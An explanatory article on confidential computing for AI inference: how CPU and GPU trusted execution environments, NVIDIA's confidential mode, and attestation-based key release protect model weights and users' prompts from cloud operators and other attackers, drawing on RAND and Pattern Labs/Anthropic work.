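# Trusted execution environments for protecting AI model weights and user data

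## What a trusted execution environment is and whom it is meant to keep out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. It can also prove to a remote user which software it is running. AI developers are interested in TEEs because ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while it is being processed.

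Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk (data at rest) and data crossing a network (data in transit). It cannot protect data that a processor is working on (data in use), because software must decrypt the data into memory before the processor can compute on it. Whoever controls the machine can then read it.

For AI, the data in use include the model itself. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Inference means running the finished model on a new prompt. The program turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of matrix multiplications, and converts the result back into text. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic,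 the weights, the prompt and the answer must all be unencrypted during this arithmetic.

RAND, a US research organisation, set out the case for guarding model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The weights are the product of everything that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the calculation, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. After that, nobody monitors how the thief uses the model or enforces the owner's restrictions, and the owner cannot take the copy back. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its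 time had leaked and could not be recovered.

Weights are also the part of an AI system that can be locked down. They run to terabytes, and few tasks require anyone to read them in full, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques behind the models. RAND describes this know-how as scattered across code, documents, messages and people, and far harder to contain. A TEE does little to prevent its loss.

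### Three parties and their secrets

Suppose a hospital buys access to a proprietary language model to summarise patient records, and the model's developer runs it on a server rented from a cloud provider. In the terms that Pattern Labs and Anthropic use, the hospital is the data owner, the developer is the model owner and the cloud company is the service provider.

The hospital wants to hide the records and the summaries from both the developer and the cloud company. The developer wants to hide the weights from the hospital and the cloud company. The cloud company has no secrets of its own to protect, but it wants to assure the other two that it cannot see theirs, which also makes it easier to sell them the service. It cannot assure them of this on an ordinary server, because an administrator with enough rights, or an intruder who has stolen those rights, can copy both the records and the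 weights out of memory.

A system may protect the weights without protecting the records, or the reverse. If the hospital's encrypted connection ends at a cloud company server that decrypts each record before passing it to the TEE, the cloud company can read every record, even though the weights may be safe. A description of a service that uses a TEE is therefore incomplete unless it says whose secrets the TEE protects and from whom.

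One party can also hold two roles. An AI company with its own data centres is both model owner and service provider, so the hospital has only one company to worry about. If the developer instead installs the model in the hospital's own server room, the hospital has the opportunity to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights out of its own reach too, from the start of training.

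### What makes the environment trusted

The usual definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include major providers of the technology. The paper defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by running the computation inside a hardware-based TEE that is "attested", meaning that it has proved what it runs. The consortium requires hardware because any layer of a computer is only as secure as the layers beneath it. Software protection fails once an attacker controls the software below it, and the hardware has no layer beneath it. The definition allows for TEEs outside the cloud and in different kinds of hardware, including GPUs and network cards.

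A TEE, in the consortium's account, gives some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view the data inside it, cannot alter those data and cannot alter the code. These are goals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties that are closer to the machinery:

- Isolation. The hardware makes the TEE's memory inaccessible, even to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can normally read everything.
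- No debugging access. Engineers ordinarily have tools that pause a program, trace its steps or count its operations. Inside the TEE these are off, since any of them would let the cloud company watch the hospital's records go by.
- Attestation. The TEE produces a signed document showing that it runs the expected code, which a distant party can check before sending anything secret.

In the consortium's text, attestation is optional for a TEE but required for confidential computing. An unattested TEE may still be useful to someone who owns and physically controls the computer. Outsiders such as the hospital need attestation because they will never see the server, and a compromised machine could otherwise be passed off as a TEE.

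Keeping the program itself secret is also optional, and AI systems usually don't do it. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe puts a generic program into the TEE that contains no secrets and loads whatever model it receives. The weights arrive later as encrypted data. All three parties can then read the program's source code and check that it leaks nothing, without the developer showing anyone the model.

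Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting them, would in principle remove the need for trusted hardware. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. With homomorphic encryption on its own, the hospital would also be unable to tell whether the server had done the right calculation.

### From enclaves to confidential virtual machines

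The term comes from mobile phones. The Open Mobile Terminal Platform, an industry body, defined the TEE for handsets before 2010, and phone makers then used TEEs for payments, fingerprint matching and copy protection for films. When a TEE protects films from copying, it keeps out the phone's owner. The idea of a computer that hides things from whoever possesses it is thus older than its use in the cloud, and it was controversial among free software advocates from early on.

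Intel brought the idea to PC processors in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets a program set aside private regions of memory, which Intel calls enclaves. An enclave in this narrow sense holds one program or container (a program packaged with the files it needs) and little else, so developers have to adapt their software to run inside it. Intel later dropped SGX from its desktop chips and kept it for servers.

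The next generation of hardware protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies rent these out and use a program called a hypervisor to run many of them on one server. AMD introduced its version, SEV-SNP, in 2021, and Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in 2023. The hypervisor still starts and schedules a protected, or "confidential", virtual machine but cannot read its memory. Existing software needs far less rewriting to run in one, but the protected boundary now contains a complete operating system and all its services, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider additional attack surface. Despite their name, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are a form of virtual machine.

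The operating system inside a confidential virtual machine also has to treat the hypervisor underneath it as hostile. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, explains that Linux developers traditionally guarded against hostile programs running on top of the kernel and a limited set of outside attackers on the network or at hardware ports. A hostile hypervisor can attack in ways that this traditional view left out.

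None of this was enough for large AI models, which run on GPUs. A TEE that covers only the main processor stops protecting the weights when they move to the GPU. Nvidia added confidential computing support with its H100 generation in 2022, which lets the GPU join the TEE and encrypt its link to the processor. In 2024, RAND still described confidential computing on GPUs as nascent and possibly not ready for production.

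### Whom the hardware keeps out, and whom it cannot

Pattern Labs and Anthropic start from a harsh assumption. The attacker has complete control of every machine and network resource in the system, and only the inside of the TEE is off limits. Applied to the hospital, and with the consortium's own list added, the TEE should hold against:

- the host's software, meaning the operating system, the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and any other program on the server
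- the cloud company's administrators, and anyone who has taken over their accounts
- the network and storage around the server, where an attacker may tamper with traffic or copy the encrypted weights
- the other parties to the arrangement, since each treats the other two as possible attackers
- a person who reaches the hardware with fairly simple means, for example by plugging a device into a port or listening in on the wires between chips.

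The hospital and the developer must still trust:

- the chip maker, which designs the isolation, manufactures the chip and puts secret keys into it
- the firmware that operates the TEE's own machinery on the processor and the GPU
- the code inside the TEE, with all its libraries
- the cryptography that protects the memory, the weights and the signatures.

An ordinary cloud customer has to trust everything in both lists, so a TEE does reduce what the customer must trust. Of the things that must still be trusted, the code inside the TEE is the easiest to overlook. The hardware will isolate a program even if that program writes every patient record to a log and sends the log abroad. Attestation lets the hospital verify which program is running, but someone must still have read the code to know what it does with the records.

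A TEE does not stop a cloud company from switching the server off. The consortium's threat model also excludes attacks during the processor's manufacture and physical attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip open and examining it under an electron microscope. Chip makers differ in how they treat physical attacks that fall between these and the simple ones. A TEE's protection also assumes that an attacker cannot work out secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. The consortium makes chip makers, other suppliers and application developers jointly responsible for preventing such leaks, which in practice leaves much of the work to the application developers.

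These exclusions reflect a modest goal. The Confidential Computing Consortium wants to make attacks that read a TEE's contents no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concluded that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own, and advised users to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost of development. The industry's own account has also become more cautious. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) presents the technology as a set of capabilities that bring more benefit the more deeply an organisation builds them into its servers, network and applications.

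### RAND's security levels

Nation states are the attackers that matter most for the weights of a frontier model, meaning a model at least as capable as the best of its time. RAND's 2024 report sorts defences into five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers that a system can likely withstand. For the upper three levels, it states how many independent layers of defence a system needs. A layer is independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed.

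| Level | Attackers | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | none specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | none specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations | 4 |
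| SL5 | The most capable nations in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the proviso "when available". RAND interviewed more than thirty experts, who disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. But the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights.

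RAND asks for three assurances, because TEEs can serve many purposes and an unsuitable one would not keep the weights secret. The TEE must include protection against physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and exist nowhere else. The TEE must also run only signed code that auditors have already examined, and that code must do nothing except decrypt the weights, run inference and output the model's response.

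The requirement for physical protection goes beyond the industry's definition, which leaves out the sophisticated physical attacks a state could mount. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs had no physical protection. The rule about keys excludes a common and convenient arrangement in which a key service elsewhere in the cloud holds the key, and no chip can meet the audit requirement.

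Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic adopted the same three assurances for SL4 and SL5. Their agreement with RAND is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to the company.

SL5 keeps all of this and adds to it. RAND offers two options for storing weights at that level, a completely isolated network or a special device that keeps the weights themselves, and not only their key, inside the TEE. The device has a tamperproof enclosure, and its hardware limits it to inference and a restricted form of further training. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and considered SL5 as a whole out of reach at the time. The first *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements for AI data centres, takes its terminology from RAND's report.

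RAND's newer guidance does not change the three assurances. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is for organisations that want practical steps to reduce the main risks of an AI system. Its *Baseline Security Controls* include a secure enclave for data during processing. RAND had reserved this measure for SL4, but the baseline control is much less demanding than the 2024 list. The guide's page on the subject, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, gives a general description and a list of products but does not mention security levels. It also uses "attestation" more broadly, to include statements about a model's fairness or performance. The page repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof. The 2024 report is a better guide for protecting frontier weights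 because it treats physical protection as something the buyer has to check.

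## How processors and GPUs keep weights and prompts isolated

Suppose the hospital's model runs on a server with an Intel or AMD processor and several NVIDIA GPUs. The developer's weights are stored encrypted in the cloud company's storage, and a patient record arrives over the network. Both have to reach a GPU, which does the computation, and the summary has to come back. On the way, they pass through the processor's memory, the link from the processor to the GPU, the GPU's memory and often a link between GPUs. Different keys protect them at different stages, and they are often unencrypted inside the GPU.

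### From storage into the processor's memory

The weights start out encrypted with a key that the developer controls. The patient record is encrypted in transit with a key that the hospital's computer sets up with the program in the TEE, provided that the connection ends inside the TEE. The host carries both as ciphertext (encrypted data), which reveals little more than their size.

A confidential virtual machine divides its memory into private and shared pages. Disks and network cards can read and write memory without going through the processor's cores, so the processor restricts these untrusted devices to the shared pages. Software in the virtual machine copies the encrypted weights from the shared pages into private pages and decrypts them there once a key broker has released the key.

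Programs in the virtual machine can now read the weights and the record, but both remain encrypted in the memory chips. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode by IBM Research and Ohio State University, each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses this key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt data coming back. The key belongs to neither the developer nor the hospital, and the hypervisor never holds it. Someone who probes the wires between processor and memory sees only ciphertext. However, the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, and this has helped attackers.

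Larger servers have two processors, and data may pass between them. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, report that Intel's link between processors has its own cryptographic unit, which encrypts this traffic and checks it for tampering. The data are unencrypted inside the processor chip, in its caches and registers.

At this stage, any software running in the virtual machine, including its operating system, can access the weights and the record. That software must also encrypt anything it writes to disk because, as Chrapek and colleagues point out, TDX does not do this automatically.

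### Why the hypervisor cannot rearrange the pages

Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading private memory, but the hypervisor could still do harm by moving encrypted pages around. A virtual machine numbers its own memory pages, and a table translates each number into a location in physical memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor writes that table. A hostile hypervisor could save a copy of an encrypted page, wait until the virtual machine changed the contents, and put the old copy back. It could also swap two pages. Neither attack requires the encryption key, and either could make a program act on the wrong data.

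AMD and Intel prevent this differently. An AMD processor with SEV-SNP keeps a second table, the reverse map, which records the owner of each page of physical memory and the page number where it belongs. The processor compares the two tables when it translates an address. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the processor marks it unconfirmed, and the virtual machine gets an error instead of the wrong data until it accepts the change.

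In Intel's TDX, a small program signed by Intel, called the TDX module, manages the translation table for private pages instead of the hypervisor. The module runs in a protected mode of the processor. To add or remove a page, the hypervisor must send the module a request, and the module rejects requests that break its rules.

AMD's older technology, SEV, encrypted memory without this check on the page tables. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) treats SEV as the minimum for a confidential GPU but recommends SEV-SNP because it protects memory integrity.

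### The bounce buffer

The GPU is a separate device on PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its expansion cards. Like a disk or a network card, it cannot read the virtual machine's private pages. NVIDIA's solution is a staging area in shared memory called the bounce buffer. A block of weights crosses it in three steps:

1. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, encrypts the block under a session key and adds a tag that will reveal any tampering.
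2. The driver puts the encrypted block into the bounce buffer, where any software on the host can read it.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the block into a protected region of the GPU's memory.

The patient record takes the same route, and the summary returns along it. By this point, the weights have been encrypted under three different keys: the developer's key in storage, the virtual machine's key in the processor's memory, and the session key on PCIe.

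The session key comes from a handshake at start-up, in which the driver and the GPU use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a secret over a line that others can overhear. The driver also checks that the GPU is genuine, since the host could otherwise put an impostor in between. The two sides then derive separate keys from the shared secret for separate purposes. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for the H100. Six protect traffic with the GPU's control processor, six protect traffic with its security processor, and 32 belong to eight copy engines, each of which has different keys for the two directions and for the operating system and applications.

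The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It combines the key with a number that changes for every message, because the key alone would always turn the same message into the same ciphertext. The sender and receiver each derive this number from their own count of messages. If an attacker records a valid message and resends it, the receiver's count has increased, so the authentication tag no longer matches and the message fails. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the key must be replaced before the numbers run out, and that NVIDIA's software normally does this. But according to NVIDIA's (2025) August release notes, the software could not yet replace keys on Blackwell GPUs or on a group of eight Hopper GPUs. For the Hopper group, the only way to get new keys was to restart the virtual machine, and NVIDIA conceded that an attacker with full access to the host could collect ciphertext in the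 meantime and try to break it.

### What the host can see on the way

A hostile host can read the bounce buffer at any time, so any unencrypted data in it is exposed. Gu and colleagues checked for such data on an H100 with an AMD processor. They identified six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU, and examined each by reading the driver's code and monitoring the traffic.

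On the route that carries commands to the GPU's control processor, the driver encrypted each command's contents but left most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. The host could follow the status of commands, and could repeat, reorder or drop them by changing the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. On another route, the duration of a transfer could reveal its size, because large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones. Gu and colleagues reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data too.

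None of these findings exposes weights or prompts, but the test did not establish whether the most important data route is secure. AI programs normally move their data through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, and the parts of CUDA involved are closed source. Gu and colleagues marked the confidentiality and integrity of that route as unknown. NVIDIA states that everything entering or leaving the GPU is encrypted. That may well be true of the data themselves, but outsiders cannot verify it for the CUDA route.

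### Direct encrypted links

The bounce buffer requires an extra copy of all data sent through it and makes the processor do encryption in software. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that only about one processor core at a time could encrypt data for each B200 GPU, which limited the link between processor and GPU to roughly 10 gigabytes per second.

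Two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, are meant to make the bounce buffer unnecessary. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and then admit it to its own TEE. IDE uses hardware at each end of the PCIe link to encrypt the traffic and protect it against tampering. Once the virtual machine has accepted the GPU, the GPU can read and write private pages directly. The command bookkeeping should also benefit because it would no longer have to be in shared memory.

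A direct link gives the GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory, so the check on the GPU has to be reliable. A faulty or malicious GPU that uses a bounce buffer can reach only what the driver has put in the shared pages.

The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed direct links as an option for Blackwell but elsewhere described them as a future feature. The B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested with an Intel processor in 2026 still used bounce buffers.

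### Inside the GPU

The H100's confidential mode developed from an older feature for protected films, which kept each decoded film in a region of GPU memory. Other parts of the GPU could read that region, but only the display hardware could send its contents out. Confidential mode sets aside a similar region for computation. The administrator turns the mode on with a setting that takes effect after a reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory.

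In this mode the hardware enforces a few rules:

- The host cannot read or write the protected region over PCIe.
- A computing unit that has used data from the protected region cannot touch memory outside it.
- A copy engine may move data out of the region, but encrypts them as it does so.
- The performance counters and the debugging port are off, and the server's remote-management controller can see little more than the card's health.

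Gu and colleagues tested the barrier against the host by acting as a hostile administrator. They read all 16 megabytes of the H100's control registers (small memory cells that hold the GPU's settings and status), four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode, where nearly all the others returned zero. The host could still read 1,042 fields in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what these fields are for, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain why the host needs them.

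The H100 does not encrypt its protected region, so only the rules above keep others from reading the weights and the patient record there. NVIDIA considers this acceptable because the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as the GPU chip, with no exposed wires for an ordinary probe. Gu and colleagues likewise describe an attack on the package as difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes it. Excluding it is reasonable when the attacker is a dishonest technician, but less so for the state laboratories that RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand.

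Software inside the confidential virtual machine can also reach the data, because it controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore treat a break-in to the virtual machine as a break-in to the GPU as well. A security flaw in the virtual machine's operating system can expose the data even if the GPU itself is secure.

Running a model without a GPU is one way to keep its weights out of unencrypted memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran the Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion weights, entirely on Intel processors inside TEEs. The weights then never cross PCIe, and the processor encrypts them whenever they leave the chip. This suits smaller models, but the largest ones need GPUs or similar chips to answer at a useful speed.

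### Native protection and bridging

NVIDIA's confidential mode is an example of what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call native support, in which the accelerator (a GPU or another chip built for AI arithmetic) has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. Their June 2025 paper compares it with bridging, which extends a TEE on the processor to cover an accelerator that has none of these features or doesn't use them.

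Native support comes in two forms. In the first, only the accelerator can obtain the keys to the weights and prompts, so the processor passes along ciphertext it cannot read, and its programs don't need a TEE. In the second, a TEE on the processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. NVIDIA's system takes the second form, and Gu and colleagues note that it cannot operate without a confidential virtual machine. If only the accelerator held the keys, the virtual machine's operating system could not leak the weights.

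Bridging relies on controlling access to the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. In the first, the hardware can reserve the accelerator for the processor cores that belong to the TEE. It can also add one-way memory, where the TEE writes inputs to an area that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes outputs to an area that only the TEE can read. In the second, the designers can define the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which puts any accelerator attached to it inside the boundary.

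Both versions of bridging leave the data unencrypted on the link between the processor and the accelerator. Access rules restrict software on the host, but they can't stop a device physically attached to the link from reading the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that bridging is "not airtight" and may also be open to side-channel attacks. An attacker could also use the accelerator's debugging tools and performance counters unless someone turns them off separately. An ordinary accelerator also cannot produce a signed report about itself, so the hospital and the developer have to trust the cloud company to have installed the right device.

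HIX, an academic design from 2019, had a similar weakness. To protect the GPU, it changed the hardware that connects the processor to its devices, but according to Gu and colleagues, it did not defend against physical attacks on PCIe or the GPU's memory. Graviton, a rival design from 2018, changed the GPU itself. Its inventors could only test it in emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs were closed to them. Chipmakers were in a better position to build native protection, and NVIDIA was the first to sell it for GPUs.

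Bridging may still be enough where the model owner also owns the building and guards the servers. It is a poor fit for the hospital, which cannot control who opens the cloud company's racks.

### When the model needs several GPUs

The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes per weight takes 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two GPUs. A common way to run a model on several GPUs is to split each large matrix across them and have them exchange partial results at every layer.

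NVIDIA's GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe, and larger servers connect the links through switch chips. These results make up most of the traffic because each GPU already has its share of the weights. An unprotected NVLink is therefore a greater risk to the patient record than to the weights.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the traffic they send each other over their direct links. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts only PCIe traffic, and NVIDIA supports it on just one type of air-cooled server. The cloud company has to assign all eight GPUs and all four switch chips in the server to one confidential virtual machine, so no other customer's software can reach the links. Someone who managed to tap the links inside the server could still read the traffic.

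Blackwell's NVLink has encryption hardware. The encrypted link runs at close to the speed of the unencrypted one, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes allow only one B200 per virtual machine and call the limit temporary. A later post on NVIDIA's developer blog announces support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s with NVLink encryption on.

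Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected group to a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as the first TEE at that scale. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts "every bus" across 72 GPUs and 36 processors, including all of NVLink. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the speed of an unencrypted system. These claims come from the product's maker and the trade press, so they carry less weight than the hands-on studies of the H100 and the B200.

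| Hardware | Is GPU memory encrypted? | Is traffic between GPUs encrypted? | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | No | No | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell for data centres (B200, B300) | Disputed, probably not | Yes | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Yes | Not applicable | 1 GPU (August 2025) |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Unclear | Yes, according to VentureBeat | 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

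### Does Blackwell encrypt its memory?

Published accounts disagree about whether the B200 encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that weights and data stay encrypted the entire time, including in GPU memory. But their list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. They also state that they measured performance and did not examine security, so they did not test the claim in their introduction.

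NVIDIA's documents suggest but don't confirm that the B200's memory is unencrypted. In its release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for servers, encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The B200's entry is almost the same but lacks that statement. The difference makes engineering sense because the RTX card's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where a probe can reach the wires, while the B200, like the H100, uses HBM inside the package. NVIDIA's white paper also lists PCIe and the processor's memory, but not HBM, as places where probing must reveal nothing.

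Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a developer should assume that weights in a B200 are unencrypted. It is also unclear whether Rubin encrypts them, because "every bus" may not include the connection between a GPU and its own memory.

### Accelerators from other makers

The evidence about NVIDIA's GPUs does not apply to other chips, even where a cloud company also labels them confidential computing. For instance, AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on AMD processors but does not by itself protect data on an AMD GPU.

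Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, and builds its cloud servers around the Nitro System, which separates customers' virtual machines from Amazon's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say Nitro is meant to prevent all access by Amazon's operators, and NCC Group, a security firm, has reviewed that claim. This protection is useful whatever chip is in the server, but it is different from encrypting the link to an accelerator, so a customer with weights to protect needs to ask about both.

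Apple and Google have built confidential AI services on chips they designed themselves: Private Cloud Compute on Apple silicon and Private AI Compute on Google's TPUs. A company that designs the whole machine has more freedom than researchers had with NVIDIA's closed GPUs. Gu and colleagues similarly note that academic researchers could more easily change the hardware of IPUs and NPUs, two less common kinds of AI chip. For any of these systems, it is useful to ask the same questions as for the hospital's record passing through the NVIDIA server: where the data are unencrypted, who holds the key on each link, and whether the chip itself can prove what it runs.

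### Models spread over many machines

A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them, the largest protected group that Blackwell offers, hold a little under 1.5 terabytes. A model with two trillion weights needs two terabytes at one byte per weight, so it must spread beyond that group. The GPUs also need room for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress.

Ordinary AI clusters move data between GPUs in different machines with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read directly from a GPU's memory. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. The two conflict because the network card is outside the TEE, and the GPU is not allowed to release unencrypted data to it.

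Data sent between GPUs on different machines must take a longer route, through the virtual machine on each side. The sending GPU encrypts the data for its own virtual machine, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The receiving virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts it for its GPU, which then decrypts it. The next machine has to wait for all three encryptions and three decryptions before it can use the results.

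Companies also spread models across machines for efficiency. In one common arrangement, some machines process the prompt and others generate the answer. The key-value cache, which holds intermediate results the model has computed from the prompt, must then be sent between them. Asad and Grunseid describe this kind of transfer as structurally harder in confidential mode, though they did not measure it.

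Each added machine has its own hypervisor, confidential virtual machine and firmware, all of which the developer has to check before giving the machine a share of the weights. An attacker who breaks into one machine gets only that machine's share, but may also see the intermediate results of every prompt that passes through it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their design, so their paper offers little guidance on protecting a model split across machines.

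A service with many users can avoid this problem by running separate copies of a model, each inside its own protected group. The problem arises when one copy is too large for its group, or when the operator splits the work on each prompt between machines. With Rubin, a single copy could use up to 72 GPUs before it had to communicate over an ordinary network.

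## How attestation releases the key to the weights

A developer uses attestation to check what software a machine is running before giving it the key to the model weights. A key broker, the service that controls the key, sends it only if the machine's signed attestation report meets the developer's policy. A machine that fails the check still has the encrypted weights but can't decrypt them.

### From start-up to decryption

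Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for this exchange, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar one for servers with its GPUs. The exchange begins when the cloud company starts the confidential virtual machine.

1. Each piece of start-up software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file gives a different hash. This process, known as measured boot, doesn't stop the host from starting a modified kernel, but the modified kernel cannot start without leaving a record.
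2. The hardware chains the hashes together. It keeps a running value m and updates it with `m_new = H(m_old || component)`, where H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data. Software can extend this value but cannot set it, so a malicious program cannot erase the record of its own loading. The value after the last component is the measurement.
3. A program inside the TEE asks the key broker for the key. The key broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it uses only once and that the attestation report must contain. Without it, the host could resend a report from last month, when the machine was still running approved software.
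4. The program creates a one-time pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. The processor puts the public key, the challenge and the measurement into an attestation report and signs it. Because the signature covers the public key, the host cannot substitute a key of its own.
5. The key broker checks the report. Certificates must link the signature to the chip maker, which rules out a report that someone has made up in software. Revocation lists rule out chips and firmware that the maker no longer trusts. The developer's policy lists the approved measurements and settings, and so rules out a genuine chip running the wrong program.
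6. The key broker releases the data key, which decrypts the weights. The developer has stored the data key only in wrapped form, meaning encrypted under another key that never leaves the key broker. The broker unwraps it, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot open it.
7. The program opens the message with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE. An administrator who searches the host's disks finds only ciphertext.

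The hospital can use an attestation report in the same way. Its computer checks the report and then encrypts each patient record with a public key that the report contains. The AI company Cohere describes two arrangements for this. In the first, the TEE produces fresh evidence whenever the customer sends a challenge. In the second, a verification service run by Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which it renews periodically. With the token, the hospital doesn't have to check the evidence itself, but it has to trust Intel's service and rely on a check that may not be recent.

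### Tying the GPU to the processor

The GPU signs a separate report with its own key. Software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it, and that its firmware has the expected measurements. If the result meets the policy, NVIDIA's attestation software can put the GPU into a "ready" state.

A good report from the GPU is not enough to release the key, because it doesn't cover the software that decrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU. Intel recommends checking the processor and the GPU together because the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that pass between them.

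In NVIDIA's procedure, software in the virtual machine collects the processor's report, the GPU's report and the measurements of the virtual machine, all bound to the same random number. The host therefore cannot pair a new processor report with an old GPU report.

The shared number doesn't prove that the two chips are in the same server, because a malicious program could forward it to a genuine GPU somewhere else. The developer therefore relies on the GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine and sets up the encrypted session with the GPU that will receive the weights. The processor's report shows that the driver is an approved version, so an attacker who could forge that report could also bypass much of the GPU report's protection.

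The security company Census Labs tried joint attestation on early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs, and the core steps worked as expected. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a general architecture for attestation. But a common format for the combined attestation result from a confidential processor and GPU was still a draft in September 2026, according to the IETF draft *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026).

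### One changed line

Suppose the virtual machine starts three components: firmware, a kernel, and the serving program that loads the model and answers prompts. The hardware computes:

```
m1 = H(0  || firmware)
m2 = H(m1 || kernel)
m3 = H(m2 || serving program)
```

The developer puts m3 on the list of approved measurements. An intruder at the cloud company then adds one line to the serving program to copy the decrypted weights to a folder that the host can read. The firmware and kernel haven't changed, so m1 and m2 stay the same, but m3 changes. The key broker doesn't find the new value on the list, so it sends no key. The altered program may still run, but it has no decrypted weights to copy. To get the key, the intruder would need a harmful program that produces the approved value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for a modern hash function.

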